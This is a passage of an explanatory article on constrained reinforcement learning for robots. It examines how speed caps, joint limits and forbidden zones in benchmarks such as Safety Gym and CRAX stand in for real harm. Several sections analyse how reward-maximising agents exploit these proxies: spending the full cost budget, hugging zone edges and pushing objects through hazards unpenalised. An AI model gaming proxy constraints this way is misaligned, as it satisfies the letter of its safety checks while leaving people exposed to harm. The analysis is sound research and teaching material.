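# How well speed caps, joint limits and forbidden zones stand in for safety in constrained learning

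## Constrained learning and its physical stand-ins for harm

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error while trying to keep them from doing damage during and after training. Much of the work concerns robots, real and simulated, and most of it represents damage indirectly. Injury is hard to simulate, and researchers don't want to collect examples of it from real machines, so they set a simple physical limit instead, such as a maximum speed, a range for the joints, or an area the robot must stay out of. Such a limit is a *stand-in constraint*, something easy to measure that takes the place of the harm it should prevent.

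### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward, which a designer has defined so that higher values mean better performance on the task. The policy is the rule that turns situations into actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return, which is the total reward over an episode.

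Early in training, the actions are close to random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets, which flails at first and could hit someone working nearby. A fully trained arm can also be dangerous if its reward counts only widgets, because that reward doesn't discourage a fast swing past somebody's head.

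### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard remedy is to give the environment a second number to report. Besides the reward there is a *cost*, which marks a breach of a constraint and which the designer keeps separate from the reward. In the simplest and commonest version the cost is 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer then picks a *cost limit*, d, and asks for the best policy that respects it:

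$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode it produces, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over episodes. This formulation is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to work by Eitan Altman in 1999 and call it the prevalent formalism of the field. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), describes its extension to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

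The formula constrains only an average, so violations can be concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose d is 10. A policy that spends ten steps of every episode over the speed cap satisfies the constraint, and so does one that stays under the cap for nine episodes and spends a hundred steps over it in the tenth. If those hundred steps come in one uninterrupted sprint through a crowded room, the two policies are not equally safe, but they score the same in the CMDP.

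Most of the research limits the average over all episodes, but a designer can set stricter constraints. These can bound the probability of ever reaching a failure state, bound the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, or require that the limit hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the every-step version is much harder to learn, and in practice engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that overrides the policy's actions.

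### How a Lagrangian method enforces the limit

Ordinary training algorithms can maximise a number but have no built-in way to respect a side condition. A *Lagrangian method* gets round this by folding the cost into the objective with a weight λ, the penalty weight, and letting the weight change during training. Write J_r for the average return, J_c for the average total cost, and θ for the parameters of the policy network. The problem becomes

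$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)$$

This is the same problem because the inner minimisation rules out any policy that breaks the limit. For such a policy the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers the whole expression without bound. For a policy that meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression is smallest at λ = 0, where only the return is left. The outer maximisation therefore selects the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

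Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. The algorithm improves the policy for a while at the current λ, measures the cost, and then nudges the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. OpenAI explain the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Put some invented numbers on it. The designer will tolerate two minor collisions a month, the fine starts at $100, and it moves by $50 for each collision above or below the target. In the first month the car has six collisions, four too many, so the fine goes up by $200 to $300. Reckless driving now pays less, the policy shifts, and the next month brings one collision. That is one fewer than the designer allowed, so the fine drops to $250. The rule works in both directions: it makes collisions dearer when there are too many, and cheaper again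 when the car is safer than the limit requires.

The adjustment lags, though, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed why in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The weight is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps climbing while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down. By then the weight is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the cost rises past the limit again. Their fix adds terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings but doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within the limit.

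In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared a hand-picked fixed weight, the simple update rule and a version of the Stooke rule, training each ten times on each task. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the three finished with average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. All three exceeded the limit, the first two only slightly, and Spoor and colleagues state that Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce constraints.

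### Speed caps, joint limits and forbidden zones

The discussion so far has covered how to keep a cost under a limit. The mathematics is the same whatever the cost measures, so someone has to choose what to measure. In robotics, people tend to choose speed caps, joint limits or forbidden zones.

A **speed cap** is the simplest physical stand-in for harm. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports tests on two real Unitree robots, with commanded speed capped at 0.8 metres per second for the Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, and 0.5 for the H1, a humanoid. The stated purpose is stability and safety during the experiments. The cap is presumably meant to guard against falls and collisions, since a slower robot is easier to keep upright and hits with less energy.

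A **joint limit** bounds the angle, speed or torque (turning force) at a robot's joints, and mostly protects the machine. In *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Go2 with an arm on its back and kept every joint within its operating range and nominal maximum torque, even where the motors could deliver more. Exceeding a torque limit even once can damage hardware irreversibly, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet among the problems that unconstrained policies have on real robots.

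A **forbidden zone** is a region the robot must not enter. In OpenAI's test environments, the zones are circles on the floor that a simulated robot can roll through, and the only consequence is a cost signal. The factory equivalent is the space around a robot arm, where the arm could hit someone. Usually a barrier keeps people out, or a switch stops the arm when someone comes too close. A self-driving car's minimum following distance is a similar zone that moves with the traffic.

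Some of these limits are closer to the harm itself than others. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues divide the lunar robot's constraints into hard and soft. Breaching a hard constraint wipes out all later reward in the episode, while breaching a soft one does so only with some probability. The hard constraints rule out a body tilt past 90 degrees, heavy contact on any part other than the feet, and foot impacts strong enough to damage a leg or throw the robot off the ground in lunar gravity. These are accidents, or close to it. The body's speed cap, 0.25 metres per second, is one of the soft constraints they call style constraints, and by the end of training a breach wipes out later reward at most a quarter of the time. In their tests the policy never broke a hard constraint, and the soft constraint it broke most was the speed cap, though only 0.08 per cent of the time. The same model of robot therefore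 has a cap of 0.8 in one project, for safety, and 0.25 in another, largely because of how the designers want it to move, and the number alone does not show which purpose a cap serves.

### The 2019 case for constraints

The most influential argument for this approach comes from OpenAI's 2019 paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are the natural way to do it.

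For the second they appeal to systems safety, the engineering discipline behind aerospace and industrial standards. To make a system safe is to reduce harm, and in practice engineers do that by avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint on the system's state and behaviour is a direct translation. (They also hold that safety requirements have a saturation point, past which a lower cost buys no useful safety.)

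To support the first position, they identify two faults in the alternative, a single reward with a fixed penalty for danger. First, the designer has to guess the penalty, because no formula can derive the right one from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent within the requirement *while* it learns.

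The complaint about guessing has held up. *LoComposition* (2026) reports that, on a four-legged robot, a policy trained with reward penalties broke the joint-torque limit about 15 times as often as one trained with constraints, and by much larger margins. The comparison counts breaches of the limit and does not measure damage to the robot. Better-tuned penalties might have narrowed the gap, but the complaint was that penalties need tuning. The point about training time is weaker, at least for Lagrangian methods, given the overshoot that Stooke and colleagues documented a year after the original paper. Achiam was an author of both papers.

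Ray and colleagues also report the main objection to constrained learning, that it is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where alignment means getting an agent to behave as its user intends. The objection is that reinforcement learning already suffers from badly specified rewards, which look right but lead the agent to behave wrongly or dangerously when it maximises them. A constrained problem needs a cost function as well as a reward function, and people can get the cost function wrong just as easily.

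They reply that constraints are compatible with data-driven approaches to alignment, because any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that splitting the specification into dos and don'ts makes the don'ts easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling widgets is little help in assembling doodads, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both tasks.

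That is a reasonable defence of keeping the two functions apart, but a much weaker defence of the cost functions people actually write. The cost in the reply's example is the harm itself, whereas a speed cap or a circle on the floor only stands in for harm. It is far from obvious that a limit of 0.25 metres per second, chosen for one robot in one-sixth gravity, suits any other robot or setting. Achiam (2021) repeats both the objection and the reply in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and concedes much of this in the last chapter. He calls the benchmark's hazards "crude representations of hazards that arise in robotics", which can be used to test whether a learning procedure works but not to judge whether a real system is safe to deploy.

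### Missed harms and false alarms

The same chapter borrows a distinction from nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering that helps here. A *loss* is harm that has actually happened. A *hazard* is a condition likely to lead to a loss if nobody controls it. Stand-in constraints are statements about hazards, and what people care about is losses, so the two can disagree in two ways. Take a walking robot with a cap of 0.8 metres per second as its only constraint:

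| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot satisfies every stand-in constraint** | Correct pass: it walks down an empty corridor at 0.5 m/s | **Missed harm**: at 0.5 m/s it pins someone's hand against a door frame |
| **The robot breaches a stand-in constraint** | **False alarm**: it crosses an empty hall at 1.0 m/s | Correct alarm: it runs into someone at 1.0 m/s |

A *missed harm* is harm that occurs while every stand-in constraint is satisfied. A *false alarm* is a breach of a constraint that harms nobody and damages nothing. Lowering the speed cap would prevent some missed harms but cause more false alarms. Other missed harms require a limit on force or another kind of constraint, because a hand pressed against a door frame can be injured at almost any speed. A useful limit can still produce false alarms. Most drivers who run a red light hit nobody, but the rule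 against it is good because running the light makes a crash more likely.

The cost tells the learner which row of the table it is in. It carries no information about the column.

Injury measurements and accident records can help show how often the limit agrees with the harm over the range of things robots ordinarily do, without involving a learning algorithm. Different evidence is needed to show how that agreement changes, if at all, once a learner maximises reward against the limit. Suppose human operators drive the walking robot and the cap produces few missed harms, partly because the operators slow down near people without being told to. A policy trained to cover ground quickly under the same cap has no reason to slow down. It may do 0.79 everywhere, including beside a toddler, and the record from human operators would then be weak evidence of how safe the cap is. Training may also leave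 the agreement unchanged, in which case a poor limit is equally poor with or without a learner.

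## What the benchmarks penalise and where their numbers come from

A constrained learner gets information about harm only through its cost function, so whoever writes that function decides which harms it can learn to avoid. In most published research, the writer is the designer of a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks on which researchers compare training methods. Four benchmarks cover how this practice began and how it is done now.

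The benchmarks began with Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019 with their argument for constraints. In it, a simulated robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box across a floor with things to avoid. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, adding running robots with a speed cap, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the picture on the screen. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, runs tasks in the style of Safety-Gymnasium on graphics processors for speed and adds tasks about crouching, foot placement and reaching.

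### The rules as written

Most Safety Gym costs are of the simple 1-or-0 kind. If the robot does several forbidden things on the same step, the cost in Ray and colleagues' experiments is still 1. The later benchmarks keep many of these 1-or-0 rules and add some graded costs, which the designers scale by a constant weight. A selection:

| Constraint | Cost at each step | Harm it suggests | What it leaves out |
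|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap (Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX) | 1 if speed is above the limit, otherwise 0 (CRAX can apply a weight) | Falls and collisions | The size of the excess, anything nearby, the fall itself |
| Hazard circle (Safety Gym) | 1 if the robot is inside, otherwise 0 | Entering a dangerous area | The robot's speed, and what is dangerous there |
| Pass-through cylinder (CRAX) | Weight × (1 − distance from centre ÷ radius) inside, 0 outside | Entering a dangerous area | Objects the robot pushes through it |
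| Vase (Safety Gym, harder Goal tasks) | 1 if the robot touches or moves one, otherwise 0 | Breakage | How hard the contact was, and whether anything broke |
| Gremlin, a moving object (Safety Gym) | 1 if the robot touches one, otherwise 0 | Hitting something that moves | The force of the impact |
| Finger joint (Safety-Gymnasium) | 1 if the joint is outside ±10°, otherwise 0 | Strain on the hand | Torque, and the joint's real range of ±20° |
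| Low ceiling (CRAX) | Weight × height above the limit ÷ a scaling constant | Hitting the ceiling | Where the head is, since the limit applies to the centre of mass |
| Raised legs (CRAX) | Weight × number of restricted feet on the floor | None that is obvious | – |
| Fall damage (HASARD) | Health points lost | Injury from a fall | Anything the game does not count as damage |
| Bystanders (HASARD) | Number of neutral creatures killed | Killing a bystander | Wounds |

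The HASARD costs come closest to penalising harm itself. Its cave-descent task uses a small injury model. A fall of up to 96 game units incurs no cost, and each further unit takes off a tenth of a health point, so a drop of 196 units has a cost of 10 and a drop of 296 has a cost of 20.

Even so, the model is a game designer's, and parts of it are odd. In the task with explosive barrels, the neutral creatures have between 10 and 100 health points, and the cost formula counts only the ones that die. The agent can therefore take 99 points off the toughest creature without adding to the cost. Each health point the agent loses adds 0.04, so losing all 100 of its points adds as much as killing four neutral creatures. In another task, Tomilin and colleagues describe the things to avoid as poison, but the objects are armour bonuses and three kinds of ammunition. The same armour bonuses earn a reward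 in the lava task.

The penalty for touching lava is adjustable too. By default, the agent has 1,000 health points and loses one for each step it stands on lava, while in a stricter setting any contact takes all of them. Both versions are useful for testing algorithms, but whoever configures the benchmark decides whether contact with lava is a minor harm or a fatal one.

### The speed rule, worked through

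For a robot moving on a plane, Ji and colleagues compute speed from its two horizontal components and charge

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}>v_{\text{limit}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, has a speed cap of 2.62 metres per second. The cost is 1 whether it moves at 2.65, about 1 per cent over the cap, or at 7.86, 200 per cent over. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot carries almost nine times as much energy at the higher speed. At 2.59 the cost is zero, although the motion is almost indistinguishable from that at 2.65. If a policy is going to break the cap on a given step, the cost provides no incentive to keep the excess small.

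CRAX uses the binary cost by default, but it has an optional version in which the cost is a weight times the excess speed. With a weight of 1, the robot at 7.86 would incur a cost of 5.24 and the robot at 2.65 a cost of 0.03. This cost rises linearly with excess speed, whereas kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, but it at least gives the faster robot the higher cost.

Neither version has a term for what the speed might lead to. A velocity task consists of a walking robot and a number, with no person, wall or furniture to run into. The one accident that can happen is a fall, and CRAX's velocity cost doesn't include it. When the Ant or the Humanoid falls, the episode ends. The robot forfeits whatever reward it could still have earned, so training does discourage falling, but it does so through the reward. The original argument for constraints was that designers should specify safety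 separately from the task, and here the only physical accident in the simulation sits on the task side. (CRAX's foot-placement task does charge for a fall, so the designers could have done the same here.)

### Things the robot may hit for free

Benchmark designers state some of the gaps themselves. The easier constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal task contains one vase, which represents a fragile object, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. The same is true of the pillar in the corresponding level of the Push task. At the next level up, hitting vases or pillars does incur a cost, although the physics is the same.

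CRAX has a larger gap of this kind. In its Push task, the robot shoves a block towards a goal across a floor with hazards on it. Only the robot's own contact with a hazard is penalised, so the block can pass through hazards freely. This may not matter if a hazard marks a wet floor, but if it marks a place where someone is standing, the robot can push a heavy object through that person without penalty, as long as it goes round them itself.

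Safety Gym's circular hazards have nothing in them. Entering one does no harm in the simulation, so each entry has to stand for a danger that the simulation does not contain. Each step inside a circle adds 1 to the penalty, so a robot that takes 20 steps to cross gets a penalty of 20, while a robot moving twice as fast crosses in 10 steps and gets a penalty of 10. This rule would be sensible for a patch of radiation, where a shorter exposure does less damage, but it is backwards for an area where people walk, because the faster robot is more dangerous to them.

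CRAX's cylinders improve on this in one respect. Their cost rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre, so clipping the edge adds less cost than driving through the middle. The cost still accrues at every step, so the agent still has an incentive to hurry.

An agent could exploit the gaps and still finish with a recorded cost of zero. Whether trained agents do this is a question for experiments.

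### What joint limits protect

In work on real hardware, joint limits are often the most clearly physical constraints. The limits on joint range and torque that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set for their lunar robot reflect what its motors and gears can withstand. The loss here is damage to the robot, and exceeding the limits is a fairly good proxy for it.

It tracks injury to people much less well. A range of joint angles determines where an arm can reach, and an arm that respects every one of its ranges can still reach any point in its workspace, including a point that somebody's face occupies. A torque limit does somewhat better, because it bounds how hard the arm can push while it is nearly still. The force at a distance r from the joint is

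$$F=\frac{\tau}{r}$$

where τ is the torque. A joint limited to 20 newton-metres can push with 40 newtons half a metre out, but with 200 newtons only ten centimetres from the hinge, where a hand might get trapped. In a moving collision the force also depends on the arm's speed, on how much mass is behind it, and on how stiff both surfaces are, and the torque limit fixes none of these.

The joint limits in Safety-Gymnasium don't obviously protect the machine either. Two simulated hands play catch, and the constraint applies to the forefinger of one of them. One joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but the limit is 10. In a harder version, two more joints, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees, must stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Each permitted range is exactly the middle half of the joint's full range. This regularity suggests that the designer chose the limits to make the constraint moderately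 difficult, not from measurements of when fingers break. Turning the first joint to 11 degrees incurs a cost of 1, even though that is well within its normal range. Dropping the ball reduces the reward but incurs no cost.

### Speed caps set by the robot's own speed

A speed cap needs a number, and the usual way to get one is to train a robot without any cap and see how fast it goes. Tomilin and colleagues define the caps in CRAX relative to the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. The three difficulty levels multiply this baseline by 1, 0.75 and 0.5:

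| Simulated robot | Level 1 cap (m/s) | Level 2 cap (m/s) | Level 3 cap (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3.21 | 2.41 | 1.60 |
| Ant, four-legged | 2.62 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| Walker2d, two-legged | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Hopper, one-legged | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The published costs suggest that a Level 1 cap constrains the robot more than its description implies, since the cap supposedly equals the speed at which the robot would run anyway. CRAX's unconstrained Humanoid has an average cost of 1,153 at Level 1, in episodes of at most 2,000 steps. If each step above the cap adds 1 to the cost, the Humanoid exceeds the cap more than half the time.

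The most likely explanation is that the baseline is older and slower than the agents now tested against it. The Ant's Level 1 cap is the same as the one in Safety-Gymnasium, where the unconstrained Ant exceeds it on more than 900 of 1,000 steps. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), who introduced a constrained training method called FOCOPS, had earlier based their speed limits on half the speed an unconstrained agent reached after a million training steps. If the newer caps were derived, directly or indirectly, from a similarly reduced speed, that would explain the discrepancy.

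Whatever the exact fraction, this procedure ties the cap to how fast the robot can run. The HalfCheetah has a cap more than four times as high as the Hopper's because it can run faster, not because anyone found that its collisions hurt less. If a better training algorithm doubled the unconstrained robot's speed, the same procedure would double the cap, while a limit based on injury would stay the same. A collision at the new cap would carry four times the energy.

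The recipe is sensible because it allows comparison across bodies. A single cap of 1 metre per second would not constrain the Hopper at its usual pace but would severely limit the HalfCheetah, and a researcher testing whether an algorithm can trade speed against cost needs a cap that constrains both.

### Twenty-five

The cost limit is the other number that recurs. Ray and colleagues use d = 25 for every constrained experiment, in episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy counts as satisfactory if it does something unsafe on up to 2.5 per cent of steps on average. They list the value among their training settings and give no reason for it. Safety Gym doesn't come with a limit. Ray and colleagues say that the threshold is up to the human designer of a system, and they picked 25 for their own runs.

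It stuck. Ji and colleagues list a cost limit of 25 in the settings of every constrained algorithm they test. CRAX has it as well, for all eight tasks and at all three difficulty levels, even though its episodes vary in length by a factor of ten. If every breach costs 1, the same 25 permits these shares of an episode:

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | Share of steps in breach at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
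| Reach | 200 | 12.5% |
| Lift | 500 | 5% |
| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 1.25% |

The shares are only approximate for tasks with graded or weighted costs, where one bad step can add more or less than 1 to the total. The same 25 units of cost therefore represent a different amount of misbehaviour in each task, which is itself a problem.

Steps also differ in duration. CRAX's Ant acts every 0.05 seconds, the Humanoid every 0.015 and the Hopper every 0.008. On the velocity task, 25 steps therefore give the Ant 1.25 seconds of unlimited speed per episode, the Humanoid 0.375 and the Hopper 0.2. The Ant gets about six times as long as the Hopper because of the simulator's settings, apparently not because anyone chose that ratio.

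Reducing the average cost to 25 requires a much larger improvement on some tasks than on others. In Safety-Gymnasium, an unconstrained agent has an average cost of about 48 on the easier constrained Goal task with the simplest robot, and about 944 on the Ant's speed task. Reaching 25 means roughly halving the cost in the first case and cutting it by 97 per cent in the second.

HASARD reports setting its default budgets empirically for each task, to be a substantial challenge while leaving some margin for error. CRAX likewise tightens its limits at each difficulty level to make the task harder. The ceiling for the crouching Humanoid drops from 1.30 metres to 1.15 and then to 1.00, and the Spider, a six-legged robot, has to keep two, then three, then four feet off the ground.

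Across the four benchmarks, the thresholds with a stated origin come from the speed of an earlier agent, a fraction of a joint's range, the difficulty of the task, or a setting from 2019 that later researchers kept. None of them comes from injury or damage data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, writing that constraints centred on people are paramount when humans and AI work together and that their benchmark hasn't fully integrated them.

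Benchmark designers also select for tasks with an *active constraint*, meaning one that, if loosened, would let the best policy earn more reward. If the fastest route to the goal were also the safest, every algorithm would pass and the benchmark would be useless. In Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, the reward is highest along a circle, and the designers put boundaries across it so that the robot can't follow it all the way round. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents in their experiments partly to show that their tasks had such a conflict between reward and safety. Safety limits outside benchmarks don't have to work this way. A lift's maximum load, for example, is a good limit even though most journeys never approach it. Benchmarks therefore over-represent tasks in which a learner gains by pushing against its constraints, and their results may exaggerate how often that happens elsewhere.

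### The case for crude costs

The designers can reasonably answer most of these complaints. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's elements as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" the safety problems of robotics. They wanted to know whether an algorithm can maximise one number while holding another below a limit, and for that purpose the second number can be almost anything that conflicts with the first. A circle on the floor is enough, and it takes little compute to simulate. Everyone can reproduce it, and researchers can compare two training methods without first agreeing on a theory of injury.

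Simulation speed matters because results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal between runs that differ only in their random starting point. On CRAX's easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval on a final score extended about 90 per cent of the average to either side with two runs, and 22 per cent with five. A reliable comparison therefore needs many runs. CRAX's full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and its designers estimate that an equivalent one on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. A simulator that also modelled soft tissue would presumably be slower still, and researchers would go back to drawing conclusions from two or three runs.

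HASARD makes the same defence, but says bluntly that an agent that excels at its tasks would be nowhere near capable in autonomous driving or assistive robotics. It argues that simplified environments need little computing power, that video games have a track record in AI research, and that toy problems are useful for studying one difficulty at a time, in this case learning safe behaviour from images.

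This defends the benchmarks only as tests of algorithms, and Achiam's thesis accepts that limit for Safety Gym's hazards. The papers sometimes go further and treat the cost as evidence about safety. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over the whole of training because it "corresponds directly to safety outcomes", since a lower figure means that fewer unsafe things happened. That is true if the cost marks unsafe things, but in Safety Gym it also marks events such as rolling over a painted circle. The CRAX paper calls a policy safe when its cost per episode is below 25, and ranks algorithms partly by how often they are safe in this sense. Using "safe" as a technical term is harmless, but a reader who skips the definition will misunderstand it.

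The defence also depends on the assumption that the choice of cost matters little when comparing algorithms, and CRAX gives some reason to doubt that. No method did best on every task. FOCOPS did best on navigation and reaching but badly on several of the walking tasks, where other methods earned many times its reward. An engineer choosing an algorithm for a real robot therefore has to ask which of the benchmark's constraints most resembles the real one, so it matters what the painted circle was meant to represent.

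## What theory predicts when a learner maximises reward under a limit

Whatever a forbidden zone represents, a learning algorithm receives it only as a cost function and a cost limit, so we can work out on paper what a perfect learner would do. As an invented example, suppose a robot has to cross 10 metres of open floor with a forbidden disc of 1 metre radius exactly halfway. It moves at a steady 1 metre per second, acts 20 times a second, and loses one point of reward for each metre it travels. Each step inside the disc adds 1 to the cost. Driving straight across covers 10 metres, 2 of them inside the disc, for a cost of 40. The shortest route that stays outside is 10.20 metres long and has a cost of 0.

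Now the designer sets a cost limit of 25. The straight route exceeds it, and the detour incurs no cost. The robot could cut across the edge of the disc, spending exactly 25 steps inside, which shortens the route to about 10.14 metres. It does better still by choosing a route at random at the start of each episode. If it drives straight through with probability 5/8 and takes the detour otherwise, the average cost is 5/8 × 40 = 25 and the average route is 10.08 metres. This policy uses the whole limit, and no other policy within the limit has a shorter average route.

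### The boundary theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the example is typical. They show that if at least one policy meets the limit, but none of the policies that would be best without a limit do, then every best policy under the limit has an average cost of exactly d.

The proof needs one tool, the *occupancy measure*. This is a table with an entry for every combination of a state and an action, giving the share of its time that a policy spends taking that action in that state. Later steps usually count for less:

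$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big(p_0+\gamma\,p_1+\gamma^2 p_2+\cdots\big)$$

where p_t is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later steps shrinks. To get a policy's average return, multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action, add everything up, and divide by 1 − γ. The same sum with costs in place of rewards gives the average cost. Two policies with the same table therefore have the same reward and the same cost.

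Not every table is possible, because a robot can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. The possible tables form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). The solid has no dents, so any weighted average of two possible tables is also possible. A robot can produce that average by tossing a weighted coin before each episode and following the chosen policy to the end. Blending the two policies' action probabilities at every step usually gives a different table. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hallway. If the robot tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", it reaches one end or the other, but if it tosses again at every step, it moves back and forth around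 the middle.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose the theorem is false, so that some best policy under the limit, A, has an average cost below d.
2. Let B be a policy with the highest reward when there is no limit. By assumption, B costs more than d. It also earns strictly more than A. If it earned the same, A would be one of the policies that are best without a limit, and the theorem assumes that none of those meets the limit.
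3. Follow B in a fraction λ of episodes and A in the rest. The average reward is now higher than A's, and the average cost is (1 − λ) times A's cost plus λ times B's.
4. That cost stays within the limit as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{d-J_c(A)}{J_c(B)-J_c(A)}$$

The right-hand side is positive, so some blend meets the limit and earns more than A. This contradicts the assumption that A is the best.

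If A is the detour and B is the straight route, the fraction is 25/40, or five in eight, as in the example. Fan and colleagues state the theorem for finite problems in which later steps count for less. But the argument uses only averages, so it also covers the benchmarks' fixed-length episodes, provided the policy can make its random choice at the start.

In the example, driving through adds 40 units of cost and shortens the route by 20 centimetres, or 5 millimetres per unit. A Lagrangian method would therefore always favour driving through if its penalty weight were below 0.005, and the detour if it were above. At exactly 0.005 the two tie, so the penalty doesn't favour the five-in-eight mix over any other. This is another reason, besides the lag in the weight, to expect swings in training.

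### Where the theorem stops

If the designer raises the limit to 50, the straight route stays within it, using 40 units. The best policy then leaves 10 units unused, so the constraint is no longer active and the theorem doesn't apply.

The prediction that the best policy reaches the limit can also fail when the policy class is too weak. Suppose the controller knows only the two routes and has to take the same one every time. Its best permitted choice is the detour, which has zero cost and so uses none of the limit. For neural networks, Fan and colleagues claim the result only when the network can match the best reward that any policy could earn under the limit. Otherwise, the network's best policy may have a cost below the limit.

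Nor does a theorem about the best policy guarantee that training will find it. Fan and colleagues have a separate result for policies that are still some way from the limit. Write g_r for the direction in which a small change to the network raises reward fastest, and g_c for the same with cost. If the two point partly the same way and u units of the limit are unused, a small change that spends a share β of those units raises the reward by roughly

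$$\beta\,u\,\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}$$

If the two directions are at right angles, using the rest of the limit adds no reward, to a first approximation, so a cautious policy does not always give up reward.

The training method they build on this pushes the cost up whenever the policy is safer than the limit requires. They show that each update amounts to a Lagrangian step with a penalty weight that can go below zero, where the ordinary rule would stop. A negative weight rewards the policy for incurring cost, which is a sensible way to reach the best constrained policy but would be strange if each unit of cost were an injury. On the one navigation task they tried, the method earned more reward than two older methods.

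### Using up the limit and running close

*Boundary-hugging* can mean using up the cost limit, as the theorem predicts, or moving physically close to a forbidden state. Neither implies the other. The robot in the example uses up its limit by driving over the centre of the disc, the point farthest from its edge.

Physical closeness shows up most clearly with a limit of zero, so that the robot may never enter. The shortest legal route is a straight line that just touches the disc, a short arc along its edge, and another straight line to the goal. With a disc of radius r, its length in metres is

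$$L(r)=2\sqrt{25-r^2}+2r\arcsin(r/5)$$

Keeping some extra distance from the disc is the same as going round a larger one:

| Clearance from the 1 m disc | Length of route | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.20 m | – |
| 10 cm | 10.24 m | 0.4% |
| 25 cm | 10.31 m | 1.1% |
| 50 cm | 10.45 m | 2.5% |
| 1 m | 10.81 m | 6.0% |

Half a metre of clearance makes the route 2.5 per cent longer, which most human drivers would probably accept without thinking about it. A perfect learner takes the shorter route, because the reward depends on distance and neither route enters the forbidden disc. It won't leave even a centimetre of clearance, because that would add 4 millimetres. The robot therefore brushes the edge of the disc in every episode and never records a safety violation.

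A robot that steers imprecisely would sometimes stray into the disc if it aimed for the edge, so under a limit of zero it has to keep a margin as wide as its wobble. But that margin depends on how well the robot steers, not on what makes the disc dangerous, so better motors would let the robot run closer. A designer who wants half a metre of clearance has to draw the disc half a metre larger, and the robot will then brush the edge of the larger disc.

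### What a limit on the average permits

Ray and colleagues limit the average cost per episode to 25, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that has no breaches in 39 episodes but is in breach at every step of the fortieth has an average cost of 1,000/40 = 25, so it meets the limit.

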